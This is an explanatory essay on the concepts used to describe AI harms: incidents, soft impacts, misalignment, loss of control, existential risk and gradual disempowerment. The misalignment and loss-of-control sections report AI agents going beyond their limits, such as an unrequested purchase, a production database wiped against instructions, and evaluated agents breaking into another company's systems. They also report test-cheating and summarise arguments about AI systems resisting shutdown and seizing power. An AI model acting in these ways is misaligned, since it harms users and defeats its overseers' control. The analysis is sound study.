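# Conceptual Vocabularies for Harms from Advanced AI

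## What do harm, risk and soft impact mean?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) refers to systems that can write, reason, converse and act across a wide range of tasks. People who worry about the harms it may cause use several vocabularies to describe them. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful systems from doing great damage, write about misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend), loss of control, catastrophic risk and disempowerment. Philosophers, social scientists and some regulators write about lost meaning, weakened skill, emotional dependence on chatbots and a culture in which everything starts to sound the same. These vocabularies overlap less than one might expect. For example, someone can believe that a system does exactly what its makers intended and still think that it is making people's writing worse.

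Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition of an "AI incident" affects what organisations monitor and investigate and, as regulation spreads, which of them have legal duties. The specialised terms all rely on a few ordinary ones, which people in the field use less consistently than you might expect of such plain words.

### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

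A harm is a setback to the interests of a person, a group or a society, such as a broken leg, a lost job or a ruined reputation. A risk is a possible harm, weighed by how likely and how severe it is. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and an incident is an event that does cause it. In a chemical plant, stored solvent is a hazard, an explosion that burns workers is an incident, and the burns are the harm. The risk is greater if the plant is in a crowded district, because the same explosion would hurt more people.

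For AI, the usual reference point is a set of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew them up for the OECD after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, on their definition, is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

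- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

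Perset and Aranda do not define harm itself. They call it "an umbrella concept" that covers both potential and actual harm, which is awkward because their paper's main purpose is to separate the two. They list eleven dimensions along which harms vary, including severity, reversibility, tangibility and whether the harm can be quantified. They left the term vague so that each government could decide how much to cover. But the four headings then have to serve as the definition, and an effect that fits none of them does not count as an incident, however much people mind it.

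*AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms, defines harm as "physical, psychological, or otherwise consequential damage" to individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. The definition is admirably broad, but "damage" and "consequential" need explaining about as much as "harm" does. With the older definition of harm as a setback to interests, an investigator at least knows to look for somebody who has an interest and some way in which that interest is worse off than before.

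The OECD does not appear to have changed its wording since 2024. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) repeat the definitions of incident and hazard in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, and the OECD's publication page for the 2024 paper lists no revision. Independent research still cited the 2024 text in the summer and autumn of 2026, including work by Sidhu and colleagues and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

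The OECD's wording has stayed stable, but others use the same terms differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts a "near harm event" as an incident, so a driverless car that just misses a cyclist is an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Safety engineers define "hazard" differently again. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies their methods to AI, uses the standard engineering definition, "potential source of harm", which can be a standing defect or an event.

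### Terms, concepts and indicators

Distinguishing terms, concepts and indicators clears up much of this confusion. A term is a word. A concept is the idea that the word expresses, which determines what counts as a case. An indicator is an observable quantity that people use as evidence that the concept applies. For example, "poverty" is a term, lacking the means to live decently is a concept it can express, and a household income below some fixed line is an indicator. The indicator doesn't always match the concept, since a household below the line can live decently off its savings and one above it can go hungry because of medical bills.

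One term often covers several concepts. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, collected examples from well-known publications on AI. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing safeguard hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. A 2023 paper by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists both security breaches and monetary loss as types of harm. A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. Pownall founded AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, and so has an interest in the word "harm", but the examples are valid regardless. *Risks vs. Harms* itself describes risks as negative impacts "that will occur", which leaves out probability, an essential part of risk. Several terms can also refer to one concept. European data protection law, for instance, uses "damage" where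 other rules use "harm".

The gap between concept and indicator is more harmful because it is harder to see. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the monitor takes clusters of news articles about the same event, and a language model then sorts the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The monitor therefore counts news coverage of harm. The paper also argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That seems right for injuries and frauds, but for a slow change that no newspaper ever treats as an event, the lower bound may well be zero, which would give a government no information about the harm.

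The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. A theme's share can fall because the harm became rarer, because editors lost interest, or because another harm got worse. The monitor also rates severity, but Perset and colleagues describe this rating as "mostly related to physical harm", with hazard, injury and death as its levels. It therefore largely leaves out harms to mental health, rights and communities, which the OECD's concept of an incident includes.

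### Hard and soft impacts

This drift from a wide concept towards bodily injury is older than AI. Swierstra (2015), a philosopher at Maastricht University, traces it to the needs of technology assessment, which estimates a technology's effects so that a government can decide whether to promote, regulate or ban it. Assessors lacked authority because nobody can predict the future, and an engineer or a minister can easily dismiss a vague warning.

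On Swierstra's account, three restrictions made hazards manageable for policy. First, assessors quantified both the chance of a bad outcome and its size, which turned a vague hazard into a specific risk. To do that, they needed a second restriction, to outcomes that nearly everyone would recognise as bad. They drew on the harm principle of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which holds that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. People who disagree about almost everything else agree that poisoning and explosions are harms, so assessors considered safety, health and later the environment. Third, they treated a harm as technological only if the technology directly caused it, so that they could name a responsible company. Swierstra calls effects that meet all three conditions hard impacts.

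Swierstra acknowledges that this arrangement has benefits. A firm that expects to be held responsible for explosions has a strong incentive to prevent them, and technology became safer and cleaner as a result. The conditions also protect citizens who disagree about how to live, because a government that acts only on countable, agreed and traceable harms cannot easily use its powers to impose one group's idea of the good life on the rest. He connects this restraint with the lessons that liberal societies drew from Europe's religious wars.

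Soft impacts are effects that fail one or more of the conditions. Plato complained in the *Phaedrus* that writing would destroy true knowledge, and Swierstra's modern counterparts are the worries that the Internet makes readers shallow and that Facebook degrades friendship. Shallowness has no obvious unit of measurement, and people dispute whether the new habits are worse than the old ones or only different. Users also do very different things with the same website, so its effects depend partly on them. Officials and companies tend to dismiss such effects as too fuzzy and leave them to private choice. Swierstra calls them "orphan impacts" because nobody takes responsibility for them. He thinks they shouldn't be left to private choice, since a habit that began with individual decisions can become so widespread that nobody can realistically opt out.

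Researchers neglect some of them too. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, found plenty of work on social cohesion, inequality and employment, but cognitive effects and people's own sense of wellbeing were "hardly addressed".

Swierstra cautions that the distinction between hard and soft impacts is a matter of degree and can change over time. An impact can also be hard on one condition and soft on another. For example, scientists may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified organism will spread in the wild while the public disagrees about whether the spread would matter. People may agree that playing violent computer games all day is very harmful but disagree about how much to blame the game or the player. As an example of change over time, engineers once paid little attention to sustainability,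 which is now a hard criterion.

Swierstra also cautions that policymakers and technology companies draw the line between hard and soft impacts for their own purposes, to settle which effects they will accept some responsibility for. Calling an effect soft is then partly a way of arguing about who must answer for it. He says he borrows the two words as shorthand without endorsing the division. His account of their motives is an interpretation, and he does not test it against cases in which officials declined to act. Pownall and Kanayama similarly claim, also without direct evidence, that companies prefer to talk of risks because the word "harm" would draw attention to damage already done.

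The OECD's definition of an incident leaves more room for soft impacts than the regime Swierstra describes, because it includes indirect causes and harm to communities. But it requires an incident to be an event, a circumstance or a series of events, while soft impacts, for Swierstra, are typically changes in practices, such as how people nurse the sick or raise children. "Circumstance" may cover such changes, but a reporter will not find a date and place for them.

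### An invented case: one country and one assistant

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 6 million use the same AI assistant every day for writing, advice and company. After five years, people's writing is more alike, clubs have fewer members, and fewer people trust their own judgement, though use of the assistant has caused no deaths and broken no laws.

Tested against Swierstra's conditions, the changes come out differently from one another.

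| Change | Can anyone count it? | Do people agree that it is bad? | Did the assistant directly cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing is more alike | Yes, by comparing texts | No | Probably in part, where it drafts the text; other people may copy the style |
| Clubs have fewer members | Yes, from membership lists | Mostly | Unclear; members chose to leave and may have had other reasons |
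| Fewer people trust their own judgement | Partly, by survey | Only if their judgement deserved trust | Unclear; users chose how far to lean on it |

When AI makes people's writing more alike, it is hard to identify a victim. A man who used to struggle with official letters now sends ones that get answers, which advances his interests. If there is a setback, it falls on readers, or on a society with fewer styles and perhaps fewer ideas to draw on, and no single member can point to a personal loss.

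The clubs are a stronger candidate for harm. Some of the 4 million adults who do not use the assistant daily were in choirs that closed for lack of singers. They lost something they valued because of other people's choices. Perset and Aranda count people who share an activity as a community, so a choir's closure could qualify as harm under the last of the OECD's headings if someone could link it to the assistant.

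Lower trust in one's own judgement can be a harm or an improvement. A woman who doubts her own guesses about tax because she has learned that the assistant is usually right has become more accurate. Her neighbour, who can no longer decide whether to change jobs without asking it, has lost an ability that most people would want to keep. Both might give the same answer in a survey, in which case the indicator would not distinguish the harm from the improvement. Asking people whether they mind would not reliably settle the question either. Swierstra observes that technologies change the standards by which people judge them. The contraceptive pill, for example, looked like a cause of decay by the sexual morals of the 1950s, but it then helped to change those morals. If the neighbour says after five years that she is content to ask the assistant about everything, she may have suffered no harm,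 or her standards may have changed with her habits.

The three changes came about because the developer built the assistant and 6 million people used it, but none of them need have intended any of the changes. A worried citizen could still file a report under the OECD's framework. Perset and colleagues include "contributing factor" and "overreliance" among the possible links between an AI system and an incident. Either might apply, though their example of overreliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment, and here the assistant need not have been wrong about anything. In the optional field for quantifying the harm, the citizen would enter no deaths and no injuries, but it is unclear whether the number of people affected would be 6 million, 10 million or only the members of one choir.

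Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model, when spread across many people, counts as one incident or many. The OECD allows small incidents to accumulate into a serious one, but in this country each conversation, taken alone, may have been harmless, so there may be no small incidents to add up. They also note that monitoring incidents with diffuse effects may depend entirely on reports from the people affected, and a singer whose choir has closed has no particular reason to connect the closure with an AI assistant.

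## What do misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk describe?

"Misalignment", "loss of control" and "catastrophic risk" often appear together, but they describe different things. Misalignment, the pursuit of unintended goals, is a cause of harm. Loss of control is a relation between people and a system in which the people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. "Catastrophic" and "existential" describe how severe an outcome is, whatever caused it.

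In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly separate cause from severity. Their causes are misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic effects that nobody in particular intended. They expect most real cases to mix several of these. They rank severity from harm to a few individuals to the end of humanity.

Each of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose a terrorist group has an AI system that does exactly what the group asks, and uses it to kill hundreds of millions of people. The outcome is catastrophic, but the system is pursuing its users' goals and they can switch it off at any time.

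In one real case of misalignment, Operator, an OpenAI agent built to carry out tasks on websites, made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite the case as one that did little harm and was easy to stop.

People can lose control of an AI system without it being misaligned or harming anyone. For example, a storm might destroy the radio link to a remote weather station run by an AI system. The engineers could no longer change the system's settings or turn it off, but it would go on recording the weather as they intended until the battery died.

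### Misalignment

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses "aligned" narrowly, for a system that "tries to do what its designers/users want". Under this definition, a system that helps terrorists commit mass murder counts as aligned because it follows its users. But designers and users often want different things, and the system's developer, who presumably did not build it for that purpose, might not consider it aligned.

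A system can fail its developer, its users or people in general, and it can fail one of these without failing the others. A coding system that learns to cheat on its tests, scoring well without writing working programs, fails its developer. An assistant that refuses to write malware fails the user who asked for it but does what its developer and most people want. A companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking late into the night may please both its users and the company that designed it to do so, yet conflict with what most people think a good life involves. Operator's purchase went against the intentions of both its user and OpenAI, which had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods.

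Grey and Segerie use "misalignment" in more than one of these senses. Their abstract describes it as a conflict with human values "irrespective of developer intentions", while their later definition refers to goals that differ from human intentions. The companion chatbot and the terrorists' system are both misaligned under the abstract's wording but not under the later definition, because somebody intended what each system did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung avoid the problem by separating the ethical question of which values a system ought to follow from the technical question of how to make it follow any.

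The narrow sense of misalignment is more useful for finding causes. If the term covers every conflict with human values, an engineer cannot tell from it whether to look for a fault in the training or in the business plan.

The word "tries" in the narrow definition also matters, because a system can try to do the right thing and fail. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to continue occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. The outcome alone may not show which of the two occurred. In another of their examples, a coding system wiped a production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. It may have been pursuing a goal that conflicted with the instruction, or it may have lost track of the instruction.

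Much of the fear of misalignment comes from an argument that connects it with human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument roughly as follows. It is hard to specify what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever goal a system ends up with, intermediate goals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources will help it achieve that goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that could improve its own intelligence might soon become far more intelligent than us. If people then discovered that its goal was wrong, they would try to shut it down or change the goal, but the system would resist and win. Misalignment alone does not imply catastrophe, because every step after the first is a further claim about what the system can or will do.

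Critics dispute several of these steps. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Defenders of the argument usually answer with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the step about intermediate goals. Sharadin argued in 2024 that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure without limit of time or place, would benefit from ever more resources. Other critics doubt that such a system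 would maximise anything, because training might leave it with a bundle of habits that are each active in different settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling generally intelligent would be able to plan, and that through planning even a system that ran mostly on habit would find that power is useful.

They claim only that the argument is credible on present evidence. That seems about right, though the reply about costs assumes a system that could dominate humanity fairly easily, so it has little bearing on weaker ones. They also argue that an aligned system can still be dangerous, because one that reliably pursues human goals will pursue malicious ones if malicious people control it. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

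### Loss of control

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two conflicting definitions of loss of control, both from long expert consultations. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

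When a system cheats to get a high score on a test, its user has failed to direct it reliably, so on a literal reading of the European code, people are already losing control of AI. The safety report's definition excludes such cases because regaining control is simple. Stix and colleagues also looked at other industries and found that "loss of control" can mean a skidding car, a missing radioactive source or a leak of personal data.

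They then reviewed how 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments describe losing control of AI, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four leading definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used this cost as a proxy for both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They derived three degrees of loss of control from the results.

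| Degree | What happens | Where it lies on the scale | Concrete scenarios found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily and cheaply | Below about $1.4 billion in losses | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Between $1.4 billion and an existential catastrophe | 8 |
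| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation.

They prefer degrees to a yes-or-no concept for practical reasons. If "loss of control" covers every program that doesn't follow instructions, officials will hear the phrase constantly and stop believing it. If it covers only extinction, they may not prepare for serious but containable failures, which most of the concrete scenarios describe. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that each degree calls for different responses and legal obligations.

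The scheme is less graded than it looks, because Stix and colleagues do not count a Deviation as loss of control. Their concept is still yes-or-no, with a threshold of $1.4 billion. That threshold is debatable, since the same US assessment used one of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that attacked a power grid and caused $500 million in losses could therefore be a national-level event by the government's standard but a Deviation by theirs. The twelve scenarios do not help much in deciding where the threshold belongs, since even the least costly would cost about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold.

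A deeper problem is that a cost in dollars measures damage, while loss of control is a relation between people and a system. The engineers have no control over their weather station, yet it would score almost zero. Persistence comes closer to measuring that relation, but the scenarios contained too little detail to price it separately. Stix and colleagues therefore gave each scenario the same figure for persistence as for severity, which makes their two axes effectively one.

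Because Stix and colleagues required a price for each scenario, they also excluded those that nobody could price, and they left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. The technology assessors in Swierstra's account similarly narrowed their field by considering only hazards they could quantify. Stix and colleagues do acknowledge that people can lose control gradually, which makes it hard to say when they lost it, and that a run of small deviations may be an early warning.

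In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) first announced this as a "security incident", but it can also be described as misalignment. The agents acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as OpenAI put it (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI had not intended them to attack another company to do it. OpenAI later concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The incident also fits the European code's definition of loss of control. OpenAI did not know that it was responsible until it asked to have some credentials revoked and learned that somebody had already revoked them, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The incident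 does not fit the safety report's definition, because OpenAI regained control. It is a Deviation on Apollo's scale unless the losses prove enormous.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Writers on AI are also inconsistent about severity. Swoboda and colleagues found that well-known authors on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean different things. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but allows eventual recovery. Yet they also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions", and one of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial systems. Some laws set their own numerical thresholds.

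Existential risk has more careful definitions. Bostrom defined it in 2013 as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Kasirzadeh quotes this definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Bostrom's wording is broader because it could apply to intelligent beings other than humans.

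Neither definition requires anyone to die. Both measure the loss against the future that could otherwise have happened, and extinction is only the most obvious way to lose that future. Ord's other examples, as Bales reports them in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Billions of people might live under such a dictatorship over thousands of years, but what they could have built or enjoyed in freedom would be as unattainable as if humanity had died out. By the same measure, a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Many readers will find that hard to accept, and it depends on giving great weight to people who do not yet exist.

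Swoboda and colleagues would use "existential risk" primarily for extinction, because that is what most people in the current debate discuss. This would make the term easier to apply, since nobody disputes what extinction means, but it would leave permanent dictatorship without a name. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by contrast, stretches the term to include enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer manage for themselves. Enfeeblement might be an existential risk if people could never recover their abilities, but dependence on machines is not permanent by definition.

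A division by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is easier to use than either. They count three endpoints as existential:

- human extinction;
- a collapse that permanently removes the capacity for a viable human future, even if some people survive;
- permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay alive and even prosperous but can never regain meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation.

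### Decisive and accumulative risk

Equally severe outcomes could come about suddenly or gradually. Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", and the best-known examples are sudden. In a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh calls this way of thinking the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

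She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have polluted public debate, household devices give criminals a way into larger networks, states watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though the world might have survived the same blackout without the earlier damage.

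Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence causes the harm, and it affects nearly every part of society before anything can counter it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions make one another worse. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk needs central oversight of the most advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, while accumulative risk needs a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

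She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel quickly. It is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe requires, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

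Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to predict anything. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, because it leads researchers to look for thresholds and early warning signs that the paperclip story leaves out. Her account may well be more realistic, but an investigator using it still needs to know which quantities to watch. She proposes simulations as a next step and does not claim to have identified the thresholds.

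Bales arrives at a similar idea by a different route. He calls it a polycrisis threat model, a threat model being a systematic account of how AI might lead to catastrophe. It makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- The harms will interact and make one another worse. If H(A) is the harm that cyberattacks would do alone and H(B) is the harm that disinformation would do alone, then the harm from both together will be much greater than H(A) + H(B).
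- The combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales assumes a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent behaves like the paperclip maker. His case that harms interact rests mainly on how they weaken society's ability to respond. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken governments. A series of emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did at its peaks in Britain, when the health system had little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms and so have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

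Bales sees three ways such a weakened society could reach an existential outcome. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody can remove them. Competition could push institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets such as GDP, which is close to what other researchers call gradual disempowerment. Or AI systems could seize power outright. Bales points out that this would take less capability and less power-seeking in a society that had already handed over much of its power and could no longer organise resistance than in today's world, where many people doubt that a system would have enough of either. Unlike Kasirzadeh, he doesn't require a final collapse, since a stable dictatorship would also count as an existential outcome.

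Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares himself with NASA's planners, who consider how a mission could fail without first showing that it will. The comparison is fair but limited, because NASA can test its components, whereas nobody can run a trial polycrisis. Bales also sets aside how AI might strengthen defences or help governments cope. For these reasons, his model doesn't provide an estimate of likelihood.

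### Does accumulation make every harm existential?

If small harms count as existential risks because they can add up to the end of civilisation, it is hard to see which harm would not count. Even a misleading advertisement would, since it weakens trust, and weak trust slows the response to the next pandemic. A concept this broad cannot help anyone decide what to work on first, and it lets people apply the most alarming term available to whatever already worried them.

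Kasirzadeh partly answers this by saying that not all social risks have existential implications, and her hypothesis requires disruptions to build up past critical thresholds. But she leaves setting those thresholds to other work, so readers cannot use her hypothesis alone to decide which harms to exclude.

Under Sienicki and Sienicki's firmer test, a gradual loss of human agency becomes existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore what they lost. They also insist that each step toward an endpoint needs its own argument. Anyone who calls the advertisement an existential risk must explain how the distrust spreads, why governments fail to contain the results, and why nobody could ever repair the damage. Most harms don't qualify because people recover from them, as they do from scandals, recessions and bouts of false belief. An advertisement may still add a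 little to an existential risk without being one itself, as one car adds a little to climate change.

This answers the objection as a matter of definition. In practice, permanence is very hard to judge in advance, and people who are frightened enough will assert it, though the test at least makes clear what they have to prove.

People can take accumulative risk seriously without claiming that it is existential. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through repeated interaction with AI systems, whether or not civilisation is at stake. The paper draws on research into social media, where feedback from other users can change how people express themselves later. It uses that research as a guide to what to look for in AI, not as proof that the effects will be the same.

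### The country and its assistant

Most of these terms hardly apply to the invented country where 6 million of 10 million adults use the same AI assistant every day. The assistant does what its developer intended and what its users ask, so nothing in the case suggests misalignment in the narrow sense. Someone who values choirs and independent judgement could call the assistant misaligned with human values, but someone with other priorities could just as reasonably call it aligned.

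Misalignment would become the right word if the developer discovered that the assistant had learned, without anyone intending it, to discourage users from asking their friends for advice because that kept them in conversation longer. The clubs and the letters would still look the same as they do now. If the company had instead ordered this behaviour to sell more subscriptions, the assistant would be doing what its developer wanted, and the fault would lie with the company.

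The developer can still alter the assistant or shut it down, so neither of the two main definitions of loss of control applies. On Apollo's scale the case would not even be a Deviation, because the assistant has not departed from anyone's intentions. But a shutdown would deprive six million people of drafting help, advice and company all at once, so a government with the power to order one might well hesitate. Definitions based on the ability to stop a system do not cover this reluctance.

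As for severity, 6 million people are 60% of the country's adults but less than 0.1% of the world's population. That is far below the 10% that Grey and Segerie suggest as the threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody has died. The changes do not look permanent either, since a choir that closed for lack of singers can reopen when people want to sing.

Accumulative risk fits best, in the modest sense that involves no threat to civilisation, because the changes came from years of repeated use. Bales's model gives a reason to pay attention to them, since a country where fewer people trust their own judgement and fewer know one another through clubs may cope less well with a flood or a banking crisis. An investigator could look for this after the next flood by comparing how quickly neighbours organised help in districts with heavy and light use of the assistant. A clear difference would be evidence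 that the country had become more fragile, but it would not show whether the people who stopped singing had lost anything in the years without a flood.

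## What does disempowerment describe?

"Disempowerment" is the usual word for people losing their say over how they live. Most people in a society can have little say even if the society copes very well with floods and banking crises. Philosophers who write about AI takeover tend to define power as anything that helps people achieve a wide range of goals, including money and control of a useful technology. On this definition, people are disempowered when they lose much of their power.

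"Disempowerment" covers losses of very different sizes. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example. Extinction qualifies because it leaves no humans to hold power, though "disempowerment" seems a mild word for it. At the other extreme, someone who can no longer choose a holiday without asking a chatbot has also lost a little power.

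The phrase "gradual disempowerment" spread after Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment*, a summary of a paper written with five co-authors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later presented the argument in *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, and called the process an existential risk in its full title.

### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues argue that small, steady improvements in AI could disempower humanity without any sudden takeover. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

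1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without people's participation.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Those who keep people in these roles will lose out to those who replace them.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to look after them, and will drift away from what people want.
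5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so people cannot count on one of them to correct the others.
6. The loss would be worldwide and permanent. Because people need a lot of resources to live well, it could plausibly end in extinction or something close to it.

Disempowerment can happen even if no AI system seeks power. A firm might replace its staff with software that does exactly what the firm asks, and its competitors might then do the same to stay in business. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

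One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Researchers who warn of disempowerment reply that earlier machines left people necessary. Weaving machines put weavers out of work, but factories, armies and tax offices still needed millions of people.

Much therefore depends on the claim that institutions serve people because institutions need people. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again and care for people who never could, which suggests that need is not the only reason. But pensioners vote and have working children, and most workers expect to grow old, so pensions are poor evidence of how a state would behave if hardly anyone worked. Nobody has seen such a state, so the claim is a plausible reading of history but hard to test.

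### The economy

Most people have influence over the economy because they earn wages and spend them. Employers have to offer terms workers will accept, and firms have to make things people want to buy. If AI does most of the work, people earn less in wages, and firms have more reason to serve whoever has the money instead.

AI could make an economy richer while making most people in it poorer. In an invented example, 100 people have a total income of 100 a year, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital (assets such as land, machines and shares). One person owns 90% of the capital and so receives 36, while the other 99 share the remaining 64. AI then triples total income to 300, but wages fall to 10 and income from capital rises to 290. The owner now receives 261, and the other 99 share 39, which is over a third less than before.

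In this example, all of the income still goes to people, so nobody has lost anything to a machine. This is the main economic criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. People own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, these might fall to little more than the cost of running the systems, since firms can quickly add AI workers by building more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes conclude that the argument points to a great concentration of wealth rather than to humanity as a whole losing its economic power.

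This seems right about ownership. But an owner can keep the title to a fortune and still lose control of it if AI systems make all the investment and spending decisions and do not quite represent what the owner wants. The notes allow for this, though they count it as a form of misalignment.

### The state

In the invented economy, the state could reverse the losses of the poorer 99, if it chose to, by taking a tenth of the owner's income and sharing it among them. That would raise about 26 and bring their total to 65, slightly more than they had at the start.

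Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would. A state that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whereas one that depends on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure they are represented. In the example, wages fell from 60% of all income to about 3%, so a finance minister would have far more to fear from the owner moving abroad than from everyone else being unhappy.

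Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with large oil revenues to neglect their people. The comparison gives the argument some support, but Norway suggests a limit. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, with strong institutions that it had built before the oil was found. A country that still has working elections when AI profits begin to replace wages might also remain a democracy, although its situation would differ from Norway's, where people kept working after the oil was found.

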